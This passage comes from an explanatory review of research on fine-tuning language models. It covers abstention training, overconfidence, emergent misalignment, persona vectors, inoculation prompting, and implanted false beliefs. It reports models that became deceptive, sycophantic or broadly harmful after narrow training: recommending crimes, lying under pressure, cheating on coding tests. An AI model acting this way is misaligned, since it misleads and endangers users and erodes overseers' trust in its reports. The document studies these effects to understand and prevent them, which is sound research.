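| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model moved in the right direction, but not far for such a large change in incentives. Other papers disagree about how much control the reward gives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the control is direct and effective. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with different abstention rewards and found that the share of questions the models answered barely changed.

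Training can also make a model abstain more and more. Early on, the model gets many questions wrong, so an abstention is often compared only with wrong answers to the same question, and it then always earns a higher reward. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With small training batches, their model soon abstained on every question. At that point all its responses to a question earn the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from and the model can't recover.

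They address this by rewarding abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers is correct, and by using part of the first training stage to reward accuracy alone. On Natural Questions, the model then answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the three-way reward. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 80%. When the first stage rewarded only accuracy, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

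### Overconfidence from familiar data

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that familiar data can make a model overconfident, so training only on facts the model knows has its own risk. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA and varied the share of known examples without changing the total. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew with the share of known examples. With known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until the model gave its wrong answers an average probability above 85%. With unfamiliar examples, accuracy and confidence rose together.

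Becker and colleagues measured something different, so their seemingly opposite finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Wang and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to its chosen option in tests where it has to choose one. The blind-guess account could explain their result. If the answers to unfamiliar training questions are spread over A to D, the model learns to spread its probability over the letters when it doesn't know the answer, which is good calibration. A training set of known facts doesn't teach this. In a written biography, a confident sentence hides the same spread of probability.

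Deleting examples the model already knows doesn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues did better by keeping every example and restraining the model's confidence only on those it had already mastered. In Llama 3 8B, this cut average calibration error by 57% relative to standard fine-tuning, without reducing accuracy.

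Overconfidence also appears after ordinary instruction tuning on mixed data, so familiar data can't be the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever the chat format. However, the information about uncertainty seems to remain after tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a direction that tracks confidence in a base model's activations could be used to raise or lower the confidence that the instruction-tuned version expressed.

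Developers can use that surviving information without teaching the model to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then fitted a probe to their hidden states and withheld the answers it rated least likely to be correct. When they withheld as many answers as a model trained with the three-way reward did, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 points lower than that model's. They also found that training with the three-way reward outperformed a good confidence filter on the original model because it produced better answers. About 84% of the answers withheld by each method would have been wrong, so the model trained to abstain was no better at recognising its own mistakes.

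## How can a narrow dataset change a model's conduct in general?

Training on unfamiliar facts mostly changes how a model answers other factual questions, but some datasets change much more. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training data. The leading explanation is that the model already represents many kinds of character, and that training strengthens one that would give the answers in the dataset.

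### The insecure-code experiment

The dataset consists of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. The users don't ask for vulnerabilities, and the answers don't mention them. Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

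How often GPT-4o misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. The models also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of popular myths, scoring 47.4%.

Betley and colleagues compared three datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

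| Dataset | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure | No |
| Educational | Vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same vulnerable code | No |

The educational dataset is close to a matched control, because only the request differs. Its results show that learning to write vulnerable code isn't enough to make a model misaligned. The model has to see an assistant giving vulnerable code to someone who didn't want it. (Some misalignment does return if a test question resembles the educational prompts.)

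The effect has also appeared in models other than GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, one of them with 397 billion weights. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. But Nadaf cites a report by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that the effect is largely absent across open-weight models, so training on such data is not certain to produce it.

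### Bad advice and odd tastes

Insecure code is an inconvenient test case because models trained on it sometimes answer ordinary questions with code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) therefore built three other datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. After this training, models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

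*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to eight fields, including law, car maintenance and maths. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

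Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the scoring excluded. Still, a reviewer who removes only the obvious errors from a dataset could leave in the more harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the mixture to have that effect.

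Training answers can cause misalignment even when they are neither harmful nor false. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This training produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes produced none.

Correct data isn't always a clean control, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) paired chemistry questions from a public forum with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer. Fine-tuning on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning a chat model on any text unlike its earlier training may weaken its safety training, so an experiment without a matched control can overstate the effect of the bad answers.

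### A character the model already has

A model trained on thousands of bad answers can reduce its loss on all of them at once by behaving more like someone who gives bad advice, instead of learning each answer separately. Pretraining text contains many such people, including villains, cranks and satirists. Their bad advice tends to come with other bad conduct, so a model that imitates them more closely changes in other ways too. This resembles the blind guess that models make on unfamiliar questions in Kang and colleagues' work.

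Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such characters in GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They compared the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested whether each one caused misalignment by adding its direction to the original model's activations, which is called steering.

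Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine involve sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

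Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. A model's willingness to do harm is therefore at least partly separate from its tendency to say false things, and a dataset may change one without changing the other.

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that the character is in the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it can't convey a whole personality, but it can strengthen one that the model already represents. In their written reasoning, the resulting models sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

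Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

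### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced a method for finding one that needs only a description of the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows it for a trait called "hallucinating":

1. Ask the model a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that calls for the trait, and once with one that calls for its opposite.
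2. Have a judge model score each response, and discard incoherent responses and those that didn't follow the system prompt.
3. Record the model's activations at a given layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
4. Subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it.

The last step, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies to 53 traits, is

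v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

Here h(x) is the averaged activation for response x, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the responses with and without the trait. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the averages were (3, 1) for responses with fabricated claims and (1, 1) for those without. The vector would be (2, 0). A new response at (2.8, 4) would look like fabrication, because only its first coordinate counts and 2.8 is much closer to 3 than to 1.

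Researchers can add a trait's vector to a model's activations to increase the trait, or measure how far training has moved the model along that vector. A "hallucinating" vector, however, comes from a model that was following instructions to make things up. A model that names the wrong state for Benedict because it lacks the fact may be different internally.

These directions form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they changed most near the start but kept changing throughout.

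*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment. When Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the shift by penalising movement along a persona vector during training, the model learned the same trait along other directions. They proposed adding the vector during training instead, so that the model could fit the bad answers without moving towards the trait itself. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did the opposite. Subtracting a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model for each condition.

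### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf ran the most direct test of the character account, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any further training, he had the model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because only the system prompt changed, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. From many such differences he extracted four directions for each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code). The subspaces spanned by each field's directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject.

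He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

This deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
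| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace of equal size removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona subspace added at a high dose | 45.4% |

Nadaf fixed the subspace before fine-tuning, so it can't be a by-product of the training. Removing it only while the trained model generated answers eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The subspace seems to matter more for learning the bad conduct than for displaying it.

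But the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the field it was trained on. Nadaf's measure of that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The model therefore learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one, and removing the subspace may have left it unable to play any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

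Another result from the same model doesn't fit the character account. When Nadaf trained the model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The character account predicts more misalignment from the insecure code, which is what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The rates are low enough that the difference may not mean much, but the argument for the character account relies heavily on the contrast found in GPT-4o, and that contrast didn't appear in the model used for the account's best causal test.

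### Does the model become less honest?

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model contradict things it would otherwise say are true. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, using Chen and colleagues' datasets of code, maths and medical answers, each with correct, subtly flawed and severely flawed versions. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that first establishes a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. In one case, the model has information that a product contains harmful substances and must answer a customer's question about it.

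Training on flawed data often made Llama 3.1 8B less honest, but not always. On one part of MASK, the model scored 34.3 for honesty after training on flawed maths answers and 56.9 after training on correct ones. For medical answers, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On another part, which asks for disinformation, flawed code lowered honesty from 71.2 to 36.8, but flawed maths raised it.

Hu and colleagues then mixed bad medical answers into the Alpaca instruction data. When they added just 1%, or about 100 bad answers to 10,000 ordinary ones, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the untrained model, and by over 30% relative to training on Alpaca alone. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by only 8%. The two models also differed on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's answer contradicts its own reasoning:

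| Bad medical answers added | Deception, Qwen2.5-7B | Deception, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca only) | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | – |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | – | 30.6% |
| 50% | – | 26.7% |

Qwen's deception rate rose steadily, but Llama's went up and down with no clear trend. So a small amount of bad data can make a model noticeably less honest, but 1% is not a general threshold. The mixtures barely affected either model's scores on school maths and coding, so a developer who checked only those abilities would miss the drop in honesty.

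The 1% figure is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that 25% of the health answers had to be wrong. They counted only model responses that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts, whereas a model can fail MASK by telling a customer an ordinary lie.

Neither benchmark measures fabrication, because both test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, and a model that fabricates has no belief to contradict. More relevant evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but they deceived and hallucinated more. The hallucinations may include ordinary errors as well as fabrication. A model can therefore pass a test for misalignment and still have become less reliable about facts.

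Some of the lost honesty may be recoverable without retraining. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used an honesty direction from an aligned model to restore honesty in an emergently misaligned one.

### Why the lesson isn't narrow, and how far it spreads

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to behave badly only in medicine, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that this is harder than learning to behave badly in general. By their measures, the general solution is more efficient and more stable. This would make sense if one change can make a model reckless in general, but a further change is needed to confine the recklessness to medicine.

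Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, but the result is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' argument.

The change in conduct is broad but uneven. In Zhang and colleagues' models, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. The researchers could predict 20–50% of the variance in these scores from the model's activations on each question before any narrow training. The rest presumably depends on the training data and on chance.

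Li and colleagues found a simpler pattern, in which prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning and was close to zero before it. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Kaplan and colleagues found something similar for factual forgetting, which was worse when new city names resembled real ones more closely.

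Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and not a switch to an evil persona. They give three further reasons:

- **Format matters.** When they rewrote bad medical advice and odd tastes as code, with the same content, misalignment fell sharply. Across their comparisons, code formats produced about half as much as advice formats.
- **The internal changes differ.** In one model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical training and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.
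- **A prompted villain behaves differently.** When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the harm in their answers had no consistent relation to distance from the training data.

This is good evidence against a single evil persona that takes over in every context. It is weaker evidence against the character account in general, since a model may represent several bad characters, and a dataset may strengthen one only for prompts like those in training. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features. Li and colleagues' result disagrees with Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with the other fields, possibly because Nadaf looked at how a model represents a reckless speaker before training, while Li and colleagues looked at what training changed.

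### Naming the bad behaviour in the prompt

If misalignment spreads because the model takes on a worse character to fit the training answers, a prompt that already calls for such answers should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, left the answers unchanged, and removed the prompt for testing.

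They first tried the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally makes the model use both in all its answers. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals, though somewhat less than it did without the added sentence.

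The "evil assistant" prompt greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and they wrote insecure code even without the prompt. This is an advantage over Nadaf's intervention, which removed both the misalignment and the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which lowers their loss, so training does much less to change how the model behaves without the prompt. Consistent with this explanation, a prompt that described code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar placebo that did not mention errors failed.

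They also tested whether a prompt can work by relying on a fact the model has only recently learned. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then kept the model from learning to speak Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping it from learning to write in capitals.

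On this view, Betley and colleagues' educational dataset was already a form of inoculation, because the users' requests explained the vulnerable code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, obtained similar results for four other problems, including excessive agreement with users and code that passes only the visible tests. They suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the bad behaviour from the untrained model. In four of five cases, prompts that elicited it more strongly tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet some still prevented it from learning to. Those prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in samples, though this case also suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

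The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced excessive agreement much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can also return when a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version of the method that uses an invented word.

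Developers also have to know which misbehaviour to name in the prompt. That is easy for a dataset of insecure code, but a dataset of true facts that the model doesn't know contains no obvious misbehaviour. However, Tan and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that a similar prompt can, in principle, reduce hallucination. For unfamiliar facts, an equivalent prompt might describe the assistant as answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer.

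## Does it matter whether the model disbelieves what it is taught?

Training a model on enough false answers can make it broadly misaligned, even when the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the effect was larger when the model disbelieved the answers more strongly. They suggest that the cause is an internal conflict, in which the model learns to assert things it still represents as false. Disbelief correlates strongly with misalignment, but the evidence that it causes misalignment is much weaker. Their experiments also leave out facts about which the model has no belief.

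### Harmless answers at five levels of wrongness

The questions covered four subjects in which a wrong answer does little harm: school maths problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote its own wrong answers. It was instructed in a system prompt to make one plausible mistake, such as a slipped calculation or a confused name, and to state the result confidently. It then rewrote each answer three times, with instructions to make it more wrong each time.

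GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues divided the versions into five levels. They deleted the system prompts before training, which left only ordinary questions and confident wrong answers. Their control was a set of correct answers, the same size as the smallest level. These are examples written by Qwen2.5-7B:

| Level | A word problem that asks for 90% of half of 240 (correct answer: 108) | Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower? |
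|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The ordering is rough. London isn't obviously a worse answer than Madrid, and 240 is closer than 324 to 108, although the working behind 240 is worse.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level using LoRA. They then asked it unrelated open-ended questions from two sets, one from Betley and colleagues and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When the training data was maths answers, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most wrong level.

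They also measured, before training, how much probability the model gave to wrong answers of each level when the correct answer was available. The less probability it gave them, the more misaligned it became after training on them. In magnitude, this correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions in all four subjects, and above 0.7 on AISI's. They reproduced the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

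General damage to the model doesn't explain the result. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell a little after training on some levels of wrong trivia answers, but the drops didn't correspond to how wrong the answers were. The loss of refusals didn't either, since Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing harmful requests even after training on the mildest wrong answers.

### Two measures of belief that come apart

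In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it is useful to describe a language model as having beliefs. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict others. They found the description useful for highly capable models.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice question with six options: the correct answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the options through the letters A to F and averaged the probability the model gave to each option, so a preference for a particular letter couldn't affect the result.

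The second is a linear truthfulness probe. They reported its performance as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing.

Before training, both measures showed that the more wrong an answer was, the easier it was to tell from the truth. After training, the model answered open questions about as wrongly as its training data did, but it still preferred the correct answer in the multiple-choice question. The probe became worse at separating the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, and more so when the training answers were more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between open answers, multiple-choice probabilities and probe scores "internal inconsistency", and they found that it grew along with misalignment.

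These measures can also disagree for less dramatic reasons. The model was trained to write wrong sentences, not to pick wrong letters, so it may have learned to be wrong only in the format it was trained on. Outputs and probes also disagreed in much earlier work. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. Most disagreements occurred where the model's answer or the probe's was uncertain. Only one set had many cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right.

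Probe scores alone can also mislead. Jayabahu (2026) showed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe can track the answer a task calls for instead of the truth, and that refitting a probe for each condition can create differences that a fixed probe doesn't show.

### Changing one fact at a time

Developers would not deliberately fine-tune a product on thousands of absurd trivia answers, but they do update facts that a model has learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each dataset changed a single fact. They started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 for which Qwen3.6-27B already strongly favoured the true answer. These included facts about the Brexit referendum, Germany's cannabis law, Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

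For each fact, the model answered questions on the topic under different system prompts, which the researchers again deleted before training. The questions ranged from requests for pub-quiz material to help with planning a weekend in Paris. They compared two ways of presenting the same falsehood:

- **Instructed-false.** The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated false claim (for example, that Remain won the referendum), and never to acknowledge that the claim was false.
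- **Immersive-false.** The prompt described a world in which the false claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be the case.

A third dataset for each fact stated the truth. After training on either false version, the models asserted the falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then used a probe to measure how much belief in the truth had survived:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / spread

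The spread is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Suppose the spread is 0.5, and statements about Britain leaving the EU average 1.5 while statements about Britain staying average 0.5. The surviving belief is then (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, so the model still represents Brexit as real even though it outputs the opposite. If the averages were swapped, the surviving belief would be −2, meaning the falsehood had replaced the fact.

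Among the instructed-false models, those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The Pluto model was the exception. It was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 appears to exclude it. The sample is also small. With a dozen facts, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.9.

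The immersive version caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 on AISI's, where the two versions tied for mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost zero for Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. This may be because textbook facts are harder to overwrite than news, so simply asserting the opposite leaves more of the original belief in place.

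Not every kind of bad behaviour increased. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests for two of the facts. The instructed-false model complied more than its true control for Brexit and less for the cannabis law, and both rates were very low. Both instructed-false models kept their general knowledge but scored five to eight points below their controls at following instructions.

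### Is disbelief the cause?

In the first experiment, wrongness and disbelief rise together, so the results can't separate their effects. The most wrong answers are also the most absurd, and many went through several rounds of instructions to make them worse. Each correlation rests on about five levels, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily over five levels will be strongly correlated. A model that has learned to be wrong about everything might also give bad advice when asked an open question, and a judge could count that as misaligned.

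Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This also fits poorly with a simple rule that the more wrong the training data is, the more misaligned the model becomes. It isn't a clean counterexample, though, because much of the advice was harmful and their scoring excluded absurd answers.

Another possible cause is improbability, since answers a model disbelieves are usually unlikely and take larger updates to learn. Dubiński and colleagues, who created the trivia dataset that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reused, had five models write false answers to the same 5,062 questions and ranked the answers by their probability under the model before fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18–25% of the time whichever rank it was trained on, and slightly less often when the answers were less probable.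 Improbability alone therefore doesn't seem to be responsible, although the ranks probably differed more in style than in how false the answers were.

Contradicting a model's beliefs isn't enough to cause general misalignment, because inoculation prompting also works on false trivia answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, using a system prompt to instruct it to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. The trained model behaved well in ordinary tests, but when they restored the training prompt, misalignment reached 11.6% if the false answers were GPT-4.1's own and 21.6% if they came from another model.

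The best evidence that belief matters is the comparison between the two framings, because the facts and question templates were the same and only one framing encouraged the model to accept the falsehood. But only the instructed-false prompt told the model to give incorrect answers and hide that they were incorrect, and those answers may carry traces of the instruction even after the prompt is removed. Wang and colleagues raised this concern about earlier work and called it "distilling misalignment" from the prompt. Their own reinforcement-learning experiments produced misalignment without any such answers, so traces can't account for all of the misalignment, though they could still explain the gap between the two framings.

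Surviving belief doesn't fully explain that gap, because the immersive models were generally less misaligned even when both kinds of model had the same surviving belief. Something about the framing affects conduct without showing up in the measure of belief.

In the experiment whose training data covered a whole subject, misalignment was highest where the probe had become worst at separating falsehood from truth, but in the experiment that changed one fact, it was highest where the probe still clearly favoured the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues count both as internal inconsistency, because in the first case the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct answer. A developer who relied only on the probe, though, would draw opposite conclusions from the two experiments.

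### When training changes what the model represents as true

One way to reconcile the two results is that thousands of wrong answers disturb the model's general representation of truth, while a single false fact leaves most of it intact. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, offers some support for the first half of this. A researcher used LoRA to train Llama 3 models on documents that assumed an invented fact, then probed them with 40 simple, unrelated statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model:

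| Training documents | Mean score, true statements | Mean score, false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False instructions for baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Maths that varies with location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Helpful-assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
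| Ordinary maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training on each of the three false facts narrowed the gap, and refitting the probe afterwards didn't remove the effect. But training on ordinary maths problems narrowed it by 0.13, almost as much as the false facts' average of 0.15, so the narrowing may come partly from training on unusual text, whether or not it is true. In the 8-billion-weight model, nearly all of the change was a fall in the scores of true statements, which suggests that the model hadn't come to accept falsehoods in general, at least according to the probe.

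Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide a harder test of the idea that asserting falsehoods without believing them causes misalignment. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters who hold views now known to be false. A model playing Darwin, for example, might say that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They compared these models with one misaligned by training on bad medical advice, using a scale on which typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1.

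| Model | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from them on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical characters | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Misaligned by bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-playing models said false things but still represented them as false, and usually took them back under pressure. The misaligned model's representation of truth had changed, especially for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, and it defended false claims more often than ordinary truths. So in this experiment, saying one thing while representing another did not distinguish the misaligned model.

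This isn't a refutation, because the misaligned model could still have disbelieved the medical advice it had learned to give. Sturgeon and colleagues measured its belief in claims about history and other subjects, not in that advice. During testing, the role-playing models also had a prompt that named their character, which gave them an innocent reason to say false things. The probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model takes it to be true, a general weakness that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

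### How deeply a model can believe an implanted fact

If a model's old belief does cause misalignment when it survives an update, developers should be able to reduce the risk by making the model fully accept each update. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how far a model can be made to do this. They treated a belief as deep if the model used it on related tasks, held on to it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge.

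One study compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B believe a false fact. Stating the fact in a system prompt worked well until someone challenged the fact. Directly editing the weights associated with the fact rarely produced a coherent belief. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbooks and other documents from a world where the fact is true. This often produced deep beliefs. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. A reasoning model with the same implanted belief considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F.

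The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asserting a claim while being able to recognise it as false is close to the state that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate with misalignment.

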